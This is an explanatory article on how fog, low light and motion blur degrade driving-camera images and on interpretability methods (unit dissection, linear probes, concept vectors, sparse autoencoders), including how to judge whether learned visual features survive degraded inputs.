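# Robustness of learned visual features to fog, darkness and blur, and what it means for driving safety

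## What fog, darkness and motion blur do to a camera image

Driver-assistance and automated driving systems rely heavily on cameras. A camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers, which a neural network converts into output the vehicle can act on. A neural network is a program whose internal weights engineers have fitted to many example images. Its output may be detections, such as boxes around cars and pedestrians, or a planned path. For example, EMMA, one of the driving models that *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews, produces a trajectory directly from camera input.

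Each layer of the network takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights, adds them up and passes on the sums, often after setting negative sums to zero. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network outputs for a given image. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to some property of the image. Early layers tend to have features for edges and patches of colour, while later layers have features for larger things such as wheels or lane markings. People can describe and predict what some features respond to, for instance "pedestrian legs", and researchers would like to know whether such features keep their meaning and effect when the image gets worse.

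Fog, darkness and motion blur are forms of *image degradation*, a loss of image quality between the scene and the model. For a network trained mostly on clear daytime images, they also cause *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Manufacturers can avoid some of these shifts by specifying an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions, including weather and light, for which they designed the system. In practice, the ODD is often limited to fair weather. Yang and colleagues report that, in field evaluations, bad weather is consistently a principal barrier to extending it, because bad weather weakens perception and tyre grip at the same time.

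### Fog

Fog droplets do two things to the light between an object and a lens. They scatter part of the object's light out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. The usual model of both effects is Koschmieder's law, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied to street scenes and which fog simulators for driving images still use:

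I = J·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. L is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog where nothing shows through it. The distance to the object is d, in metres. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog, and the attenuation coefficient β measures how thick the fog is, in units of m⁻¹.

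If a dark coat and the pale wall behind it are at about the same distance, fog adds the same veil, L·(1 − t), to the brightness of both. Subtracting one brightness from the other cancels the veil and leaves the clear-air difference multiplied by t. Contrast therefore falls exponentially with distance, at a rate set by β alone.

Weather services express the same quantity as visibility. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* defines the meteorological optical range as the length of air that cuts a beam of light to 5% of its original strength, and notes that this is close, but not identical, to the distance at which an observer loses a target's contrast. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Meteorological range* likewise uses a threshold contrast of 0.05. Setting t to 0.05 gives a visibility of almost exactly 3/β. Since fog is defined as visibility under 1 km, *A Data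 Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) puts the smallest β that counts as fog at 0.003 per metre.

When visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. An object 25 m away then keeps exp(−0.75), or about 47%, of its contrast. At 50 m it keeps about 22%, and at 100 m it keeps 5%, the threshold used to define visibility.

Fog also reduces colour differences. Its droplets are large compared with the wavelength of light and scatter all visible colours about equally, which is why fog looks grey while a clear sky looks blue. Mohamed and Huang checked this on more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two datasets. In one dataset, the average atmospheric light was 0.637 for red, 0.637 for green and 0.638 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1; the other had a slight excess of blue. A red brake light and a green sign therefore shift towards nearly the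 same grey. Procházková, Mikuláček and Štarha (2026) point out in *Hybrid Contrast-Aware Fog Detection for Automotive Vision Systems* that fog also degrades fine structure, which often depends on small brightness differences.

The model assumes one β for the whole scene, but real fog comes in banks and patches. The 2017 paper calls this a strong assumption but still treats the resulting images as good stand-ins for real ones. The model also assumes a single value of L, which suits daylight but not night, when the light in the fog comes from headlamps and street lamps in particular directions.

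### Darkness and glare

Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons they free in a pixel varies from one exposure to the next. If each electron is freed by one photon and the pixel collects N electrons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, the signal divided by this random variation, can therefore be no better than N/√N = √N. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) derives this limit for an ideal sensor that adds no noise of its own, so better engineering cannot raise it.

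A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, while one that collects 100 has a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 10, the pixel's brightness varies by about 10% from frame to frame, so a 5% difference between dark trousers and wet asphalt is lost in the noise of any single pixel. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (Goesele, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a photographic rule of thumb that an image becomes acceptable at a ratio of 10 and excellent at 40. Because the ratio grows with the square root of the light collected, going from acceptable to excellent takes sixteen times as much light.

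Real sensors also add noise. *Read noise* comes from the electronics that convert charge into a number, and *dark current* comes from electrons that appear without any light. Neither matters much by day. If the read noise is 5 electrons, it is negligible against a signal of 10,000 electrons, but it cuts the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.2 to 1.7 when the signal is only 10. Raising the sensor's gain makes most of the read noise smaller relative to the signal, but it also pushes bright parts of the scene past the sensor's maximum. *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025) proposes setting the gain separately for different parts of the image to avoid this problem.

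A sensor's *dynamic range* is the span of light levels it can record usefully. *HDR Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) includes every exposure at which the signal-to-noise ratio stays above 1. The light levels on a street at night can exceed this span at both ends, with an unlit pedestrian near the bottom and an oncoming headlamp over the top. Once a pixel saturates, it records every higher brightness as the same maximum value, so any structure inside the bright patch is lost.

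Headlamps also degrade pixels they don't saturate, because some of their light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image as flare. Treibitz and Schechner (2012), in *Resolution loss without imaging blur*, model flare in the same way as the grey veil of fog, as brightness added to the scene. Software can estimate the veil's average brightness and subtract it, but this doesn't remove the random variation in the veil's photons. For example, a sleeve that yields 100 electrons against a background of nearly none has noise of 10 electrons, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. Flare that adds 9,900 electrons to both sleeve and background raises the noise to 100 electrons. The sleeve is still 100 electrons brighter than its background, but the ratio falls to 1.

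### Motion blur

A camera gathers light over an exposure, and whatever moves across the image in that time leaves a streak. When the camera itself rotates, the length of the streak in pixels is

smear = f · ω · T

where f is the focal length expressed in pixels, ω the speed of rotation in radians per second and T the exposure in seconds. A car that turns at 20 degrees per second rotates by 0.35 radians per second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 ms, the whole scene smears by about 3.5 pixels. With a 30 ms exposure at night it smears by about 10.5. Goesele and colleagues turn the relation round to find the longest exposure that keeps blur under one pixel, which here is just under 3 ms.

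Movement in a straight line smears near objects more than far ones. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) calculates the smear of an object crossing in front of the camera as its speed times the exposure time times the focal length, divided by its distance. A cyclist crossing 10 m ahead at 5 m/s leaves a streak of 5 pixels in a 10 ms exposure and 15 pixels in 30 ms. The car's own forward motion barely blurs objects dead ahead, but blurs objects more towards the edges of the frame. At 72 km/h, a parked car 20 m ahead and 400 pixels off centre moves about 4 pixels across the image in 10 ms.

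Motion blur damages small details more than large ones. A pedestrian 30 m away might have legs 15 cm wide with a similar gap between them. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, each leg is 5 pixels wide, and the light-dark pattern repeats about every 10 pixels. Blur replaces each pixel with an average along the streak. After a sideways smear of 3.5 pixels, a repeating pattern with that spacing keeps about 81% of its contrast. A smear of 10.5 pixels averages over a whole cycle and leaves about 5%. The legs then merge into one soft column, while the outline of the body, about 17 pixels wide, is stretched but still visible.

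Darkness and blur tend to occur together because exposure affects both. *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) explains that cameras open the aperture and lengthen the exposure in low light to collect enough light, which makes fast-moving objects smear across the frame. Shortening the exposure from 30 ms to 10 ms would remove most of the smear but also two thirds of the light, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of at least 1.7. The review *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) adds that a short exposure must also preserve shadows and highlights, and warns against simply brightening the dark frame because that brightens the noise too.

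Goesele and colleagues used recorded head movements to estimate the trade-off between motion blur and noise for cameras in smart glasses. In a bright office, at 500 lux, more than half of the images would be either blurred or below a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. In a living room at 50 lux, almost all of them would be. These percentages do not carry over to driving, because a head turns faster than a car and the example assumes very small pixels. But a car's camera also has no good exposure setting once the light is low enough and the motion fast enough.

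### Lost information and unfamiliar information

A network can fail on a degraded image for two reasons, which call for different remedies. *Lost information* was never recorded in the image, so no feature computed from that image can restore it. A better feature could use *unfamiliar information*, which is still in the image but in a form that the training images did not contain.

Without noise, fog would make the information in an image unfamiliar but would not destroy it. Koschmieder's law could be inverted to recover the clear image by subtracting the veil and dividing by t. Treibitz and Schechner simulated this case, and a simple contrast stretch revealed objects in parts of the hazy image that had looked blank. When they added slight noise before stretching, the distant objects did not reappear, because the stretch amplified the noise along with the signal. Photographs of one city view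 on a clear day and a misty day showed the same effect. In the mist, the windows of buildings 2 km away were lost beyond recovery but the outlines remained, and at 3.5 km the outlines were lost too. Small details disappear before large ones because software can suppress noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, and a large object covers more pixels.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, photographed a test chart in a fog chamber to find the point at which fog makes a target unrecoverable. In their model, this happens when the target's contrast drops below about three times the noise, or below the smallest step in brightness that the sensor can register. Processing extended this limit only slightly. Standard enhancement algorithms let one camera see through about 12% more fog (measured as β times distance), and less for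 small targets. Outdoors, averaging 200 frames extended the range by a factor of 1.2. Collecting those frames at ten per second took 20 seconds with the camera and chart fixed, which is too slow for a moving car.

Sundar, Thodima and colleagues (2026), in *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events*, argue that perception in darkness and blur fails partly because of "information lost at the moment of sensing" and not only because of weak algorithms. With a sensor that registers single photons, they recorded moving scenes lit by less than 0.05 lux. When they summed the detections over fixed windows, as an ordinary exposure does, the frames were useless to standard vision models. When they instead let each pixel gather light for longer where the scene was still and more briefly where it moved, an unmodified network could trace the pose of a running person. In those scenes, the network's features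 were adequate and the fixed exposure had caused the failure. The demonstration covers only a handful of scenes, so it cannot show how often this is true on the road.

When information in an image takes an unfamiliar form, the network can lose it during processing. Suppose an early feature detects vertical edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, and outputs only the part of the difference above a threshold of 0.5. A sharp edge in clear air gives a difference of 1.0 and an output of 0.5. Fog that leaves 41% of the contrast reduces the difference to 0.41 and the output to zero, even though the edge is still plainly present in the pixels. A lower threshold would detect the edge, and so would rescaling local contrast before the subtraction.

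A pedestrian in the fog of the earlier example, with 100 m visibility, shows both harms at once. The calculation assumes that the person's coat differs from the background by a quarter of the camera's brightness range, the value Treibitz and Schechner use in their plots (they measured 5% to 50% outdoors). Their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio in haze, with their figures for a small 8-bit camera, gives the following results at two distances. The sizes assume a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, and the same focal length of 1,000 pixels.

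| | Pedestrian at 30 m | Pedestrian at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast left | 41% | 1.1% |
| Difference from background, in grey levels (0–255) | 26 | 0.7 |
| Noise per pixel, in grey levels | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio per pixel | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Size in the image, in pixels | 57 × 17 | 11 × 3 |

At 30 m the person is pale and grey, but the whole body is still visible, including the legs. If a network misses this pedestrian, it is because its features rely on higher contrast, and training on foggy images or correcting the contrast first could fix that.

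At 150 m the coat differs from the fog by less than one brightness step and by only a third of the noise. Undoing the fog would mean dividing by t, which also multiplies the noise by 90. A sensor with finer steps helps little, since the same formula gives a difference-to-noise ratio of about 0.4 for a 14-bit Nikon. Averaging over a square window three pixels wide raises the 8-bit camera's ratio to about 0.7, still in the region where Treibitz and Schechner find that noise dominates. A filter matched to the exact shape of a standing person could combine all of the person's roughly 38 pixels, reach a ratio near 2 and occasionally detect a smudge. It still could not make out the legs, which are each one pixel wide, or distinguish a smudge three pixels wide from a post.

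The near and far pedestrians can be in the same photograph. If a "pedestrian legs" feature responds to neither, it has failed only on the near one, because the far one's legs are not in the image. Retraining might teach the network to guess from context, such as a crossing or a bus stop, that the far pedestrian is there, but it could not make the feature respond to the missing legs.

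## How interpretable features are found inside a vision model

Training produces a network's weights but no description of what they do, so researchers have to find a feature, such as one for "pedestrian legs", before they can test whether it still works in fog. They mainly find features in four ways: matching single units to labelled regions of images, training linear probes, fitting concept vectors, and training sparse autoencoders.

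All four differ from a *saliency map*, which is a heat map of how strongly each pixel affects one output. Software makes one by computing the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel's brightness. A bright patch over a pedestrian's legs shows that those pixels mattered, but not whether the network used the legs' shape, their colour or the texture of the trousers. An interpretable feature is supposed to identify what the network used, and to do so across many images.

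Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. They then removed the captions to check whether each network had relied on the picture or the text. Fifty people tried to judge which it was from saliency maps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

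### Single units matched to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each unit in a convolutional network by how well it outlines a labelled object, part, material, texture or colour. A unit in such a network applies the same weights at every position in an image, which produces a map of activations. They ran each unit on a large set of labelled images and found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The area above that level is the unit's "outline".

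For each concept, Bau and colleagues then divided the number of pixels in both the outline and the labelled region by the number in at least one of them. This ratio is the *intersection over union* (IoU). If a unit's outlines cover 1,000 pixels, the "leg" labels cover 3,000 and the two share 400, the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. They classified a unit as a detector if its highest IoU for any concept was above 0.04.

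That is a low threshold, since a unit and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels pass it if they share 77. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to the threshold and notes that, even with it, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged, which supports comparisons between networks but not the concept assigned to any particular unit.

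Raters also judged the method's names for units that people could interpret in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the names, compared with 82% of the descriptions. The method named one unit "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines". On a road, a feature for horizontal lines would also respond to fences and shutters.

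Single units seem to match concepts more often than random mixtures of units do. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures that preserved all their information, the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But a later layer could use the mixtures as well as the original units, so a network can hold information about pedestrians without having a pedestrian unit. The method also misses any concept the labels leave out, and a match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

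### Linear probes

A *linear probe* can find information that is spread over many units. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, records the activations x of one layer for a set of images labelled by whether they show a concept, and trains a weight for each unit. The probe's score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score predicts that the concept is present.

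Suppose pedestrians activate units A and B, cyclists only A, and posts only B, always at a strength of 1. Neither unit alone identifies pedestrians. A probe with both weights set to 1 and the bias b set to −1.5 scores pedestrians at 0.5 and the other two at −0.5, so it separates pedestrians from both.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained probes on two widely used vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. A *vision transformer* cuts an image into square patches and computes a list of activations for each patch, plus one for a *class token* that summarises the whole image. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, and a probe on its class token identified 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without text or labels, and a probe on its patches labelled the contents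 of everyday scenes with a mean IoU of 35.1%, well short of the best systems.

Probes can also show where information becomes easy to read in a network. Kim and colleagues found that linear probes identified colours accurately at every layer of an image classifier, but identified objects and people more accurately in later layers.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The probe may also have learned a correlated feature instead of the intended one. For example, if most pedestrians in the training images are on crossings, a "pedestrian" probe may partly be detecting the stripes.

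### Concept vectors

A *concept vector* is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a human concept. In TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced, a researcher collects images of the concept and random images without it, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector v. So far this is a linear probe. TCAV then uses the vector to measure how the concept affects the output:

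S = ∇h(x) · v

Here h is the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", as a function of the activations x. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

The method needs few examples. With 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried. But a random set of pictures also produces a vector, which may score highly. So they refit each vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5. This removed a false result that "dotted" mattered for zebras.

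A vector can pass that test and still be mislabelled. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, probably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. A "pedestrian" vector fitted to images of people on sunny pavements could likewise partly encode pavement and sunlight, which would matter at night.

In TCAV, S measures how the output responds to a very small change in the activations, so Stevens and colleagues are too harsh when they argue that TCAV shows only a correlation between activations and concepts. However, removing a concept altogether may have a different effect from the small change that S measures.

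In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) fitted concept vectors to outlined regions instead of whole images. Each vector had one weight for each convolutional unit. They also tried vectors that use only a few units, and recommended 16 for objects, according to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023). Vectors represent concepts more accurately than single units do because networks spread information across units, according to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024). But with concept vectors, as with probes, researchers only find what they thought to look for.

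### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. It learns these directions without being given a list of concepts. The full set of directions is its *dictionary*, which usually has many times more directions than the layer has dimensions.

The extra directions help because a network can represent more things than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and the network has learned three directions at equal angles:

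- legs: (1, 0)
- lane markings: (−0.5, 0.87)
- brake lights: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a layer has two units to represent legs, lane markings and brake lights. The first unit's activation rises for legs and falls for the other two. The second unit's activation rises for lane markings and falls for brake lights. Neither unit has a single meaning, but a dictionary with three entries can give each feature its own entry. Researchers use the term *superposition* for a layer representing more features than it has units. Real layers can represent far more features because, as Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

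Training an SAE takes five steps:

1. **Collect activations.** Run the vision model on many images and store the activations x of one layer. Stevens and colleagues stored 100 million patch activations, each a list of 768 numbers, from layer 11 of the 12 layers in CLIP.
2. **Encode.** Compute z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W is a table of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list z has one entry per dictionary direction, here 24,576.
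3. **Make z sparse.** A top-K SAE keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Other SAEs put a penalty on the entries during training instead.
4. **Reconstruct.** Compute x̂ = Dz + b. The columns of D are the dictionary directions.
5. **Reduce the error.** Adjust W, D, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by a chosen constant λ. A top-K SAE can leave out the second term.

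In the two-unit example, a lane marking of strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.74). Suppose b and c are zero and the rows of W are the three directions. The encoder then gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns this into z = (0, 2, 0), which represents a lane marking of strength 2. Multiplying z by D recovers x.

The three directions add up to zero, so z = (1, 3, 1) would reconstruct x equally well. But its entries sum to 5 instead of 2, so the penalty favours the answer with one active feature. The columns of D must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D to match, without making z any sparser. Stevens and colleagues rescaled the columns after every update.

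Superposition makes features harder to recover when they occur together. If legs and a lane marking are both present at strength 1, the same encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the correct values. If all three features are present at equal strength, the activations cancel to zero and no encoder can recover them. SAEs therefore suit networks in which only a few of many possible features are active at a time.

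### From a numbered direction to a label

Features in a trained SAE are identified only by number. To label feature 20,652, a researcher runs the model on many images, sorts them by the value of that entry of z, and looks for what the top images and patches have in common. If they all show trousers and shoes on a street, "pedestrian legs" is a reasonable label.

An interpretation of a feature based on the images that activate it most is still a hypothesis, because different features can share those images. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that are most active on nearly the same images and regions, although one responds to whether a pattern is present and the other to how dense it is.

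Where a feature is active can also mislead researchers about what it represents. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 directions on DINOv2 and compared its features with the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. For each class, they typically found one important feature that is active on the object and another that is active only when the object is in the picture, but everywhere except on the object. A heat map of the second feature for "rabbit" might show grass, and a researcher could easily label it as background.

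A label also describes a feature only on the images the researcher used. Stevens and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet photographs, as did Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for studying vision models. Gu and colleagues used ImageNet and three collections of bird and car photographs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained their SAEs on birds, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101, another set of object photographs. Most pictures in these collections show their subject clearly. A "pedestrian legs" label based on such images therefore describes the feature on clear photographs, and researchers would need to test separately whether it holds in fog or darkness.

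### What SAEs have found in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare what CLIP and DINOv2 represent. One CLIP feature is active on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to the same examples. Another CLIP feature is active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. DINOv2 has a feature that also responds to the Brazilian images, but its top ImageNet images are lamps. The researchers would have mislabeled this feature if they had looked only at the Brazilian images.

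The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions, since captions can link pictures that look nothing alike. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on a few features they found by hand, and the two models differ in more than their use of text.

Stevens and colleagues also changed individual features to test whether the output would change. They encoded the activations, reduced one entry of z and reconstructed the activations. They then added back the original reconstruction error so that only the chosen feature changed. Suppressing "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay changed the bird probe's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "sand" in every patch of a beach scene changed the scene probe's label for the sand to earth or water and left its labels for the other objects nearly unchanged.

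In a street scene, suppressing a "car" feature removed both the cars and a van from the probe's output, so the feature covers more than its label. These experiments are better evidence than looking only at the images that activate a feature most strongly, because they test the feature's effect. However, they are selected examples and don't show how often suppression works.

DINOv2 also has features for the condition of the image as a whole. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that are active only on its *register tokens*, extra lists of activations that don't belong to any particular patch. Some respond to illumination or motion blur. So a model can represent blur as a property of a scene, separately from the objects in it.

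The Prisma toolkit includes more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with up to 49,152 directions for 768 activations. Joseph and colleagues found that these SAEs were much less sparse than SAEs for language models. In one version of CLIP, about 500 or more features were active on each patch, compared with 12 to 74 on each word or word fragment in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One labelled feature may therefore describe only a small part of what a patch contains. Even with the SAE limited to 64 or 128 active features, some features still mixed several meanings.

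They suggest that patches may hold more information than pieces of text. They also found that replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes improved the model's performance, perhaps because the SAE had removed noise. In experiments on degraded images, researchers who run a model on reconstructed activations may therefore be measuring the SAE's denoising as well as the model's own robustness. Adding back the reconstruction error, as Stevens and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

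### How far the labels can be trusted

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network's activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a human concept. To test whether SAEs find such directions, Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 of them, one for each combination of three vision models, three image collections and three SAE designs.

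Each feature was scored by how well a language model could explain it. Images were divided into 16 squares, and a captioning model described each square. The language model used the captions and the feature's activations for five of its top images to infer the concept. It then used that concept to predict the activations in ten other images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 would mean a perfect explanation and 0 a useless one.

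The SAEs reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average explanation scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. The scores also did not correlate with an existing measure of whether a feature has a single meaning. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations very well without having features that people or language models can explain.

The scoring method has limits. A low score may reflect poor captions, and the check against human judgement was small, with 16 people, two features and 14 usable images. The correlation between human judgements and the language model's scores was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

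The results are weaker evidence about the hypothesis itself, because none of the three SAE designs met both of its conditions, sparse activity and nearly perpendicular feature directions. In the nine SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty, about half of all features were active at once. The nine sparsest SAEs had fewer than 1% of features active, but their dictionaries scored between 0.84 and 0.99 for overlap, where 0 means perpendicular directions and 1 means identical ones. The remaining nine, which were top-K SAEs, were neither very sparse nor close to perpendicular.

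Six of the standard SAEs, trained for two different vision models on three sets of images, have exactly the same overlap score, 0.2111. This is odd, because training on different data should produce different dictionaries. These dictionaries may have changed little from a shared random starting point, and comparing them with random dictionaries would help to settle whether they did.

Gu and colleagues measured how well an explanation predicts a feature's behaviour on new images. For each benchmark they chose 1,000 features, and for each feature they chose five pairs of images. The vision model represents the two images in a pair similarly, but they activate the feature very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, had to pick the image with the higher activation. Guessing would be correct half the time. The table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy for features of DINOv3, the successor to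 DINOv2.

| Explanation of the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top, low-activation and edited images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The pairs were deliberately hard, but written labels still did poorly on birds and cars. Adding low-activation images to the top images raised accuracy on those collections by about 6 to 7 percentage points, roughly half of the total gain over written labels. Labelling from top images alone omits the information in low-activation images.

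To make a feature's effect visible, Gu and colleagues raised or lowered it in the patches where it was most active, then used a separate network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The images that most activated one bird feature suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a particular tail pose or a bird in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which supported colour over pose as the explanation. Adding such edited images to the top and low-activation images helped in seven of the eight combinations of vision model and image collection, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

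The edits were not fully reliable either. Editing a patch feature moved its activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For class-token features, which Gu and colleagues changed through combinations of patch features, the figure was 87.0%. They attribute the failures to both the SAEs and the network that generates the images, so a failed edit does not by itself prove that a label is wrong.

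## What it means for a feature to survive a degraded image

When researchers ask whether a feature such as "pedestrian legs" survives fog, darkness or blur, they can mean five different things:

- **Response strength:** the feature is as active on pedestrians as it was in clear images.
- **Selectivity:** its activations still separate pedestrians from everything else.
- **Meaning:** the same things in the image still activate it.
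- **Causal effect:** changing the feature still has the same effect on the model's output.
- **Coverage:** the dictionary that contains the feature still describes the activations the model now uses.

Coverage is a property of a whole dictionary, while the others are properties of one feature. Any of these properties can hold while another fails, so a claim that a feature survived is only useful if it specifies which one the researcher tested.

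### Two fogs that halve the same feature

Suppose a pedestrian feature averages 4 on patches that show a pedestrian and 1 on other patches, and that the values in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that reports a pedestrian whenever the feature exceeds 2.5 catches 93% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 7% of the other patches.

The AUROC measures selectivity without a threshold. It is the probability that the feature is more active on a random pedestrian patch than on a random other patch, so a useless feature scores 0.5. For two bell curves,

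AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages on pedestrians and elsewhere, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In clear air this gives Φ(3/√2), or 0.98.

Now compare two fogs. Fog A halves every activation. Fog B halves the average on pedestrians and changes nothing else.

| | Clear air | Fog A | Fog B |
|---|---|---|---|
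| Average on pedestrians | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pedestrians caught at threshold 2.5 | 93% | 16% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Threshold midway between the averages | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Pedestrians caught at that threshold | 93% | 93% | 69% |
| False alarms at that threshold | 7% | 7% | 31% |

Response strength falls by half in both fogs, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Moving the threshold to 1.25 fully restores detection in fog A, even though fog A looks worse than fog B at the old threshold, because responses to pedestrians and to everything else are as well separated as before. No threshold fully restores detection in fog B. Lowering it to 0.5 would again catch 93% of pedestrians, but it would also cause false alarms on 69% of everything else.

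The repair in fog A only helps someone who reads the feature from outside the network. The next layer still has its own thresholds, like the edge detector in the earlier example. A unit there with a threshold of 2.5 will not respond to most pedestrians in fog A, so the feature loses most of its effect even though it remains selective.

The new threshold of 1.25 is also wrong for clear weather, where it would produce false alarms on 40% of other patches. Choosing a threshold therefore requires knowing the fog conditions the car is in.

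### Selectivity without the right meaning

A feature can separate pedestrians from other things without responding to pedestrians at all. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how easily this happens with linear probes on ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images.

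The second probe could detect horses even though its training data contained none. Over 148 concepts, these deliberately wrong probes had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions). Ordinary probes for two related concepts, sink and toilet, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from whatever tends to accompany the concept, and the same may be true of a high AUROC in fog.

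A feature's meaning can also appear to change when only the data has changed. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that the sentences that most activated one neuron in an early language model suggested a different concept in each collection of text, although the model was the same. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes this partly to looking only at the inputs with the highest activations. If a researcher compares a feature's top images from sunny city streets with its top images from foggy motorways, the concept may seem to shift because the roads are different.

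### Selectivity without causal effect

A direction in a model's activations that identifies a concept may have little influence on the output. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested this with six colours in three models that take both images and text, by adding a colour's direction to the activations and checking whether the colour the model perceived changed. Directions from ordinary probes succeeded only 3.7% of the time in two of the models and 61.1% in the third. Directions computed from average activations succeeded at least 84.7% of the time in all three.

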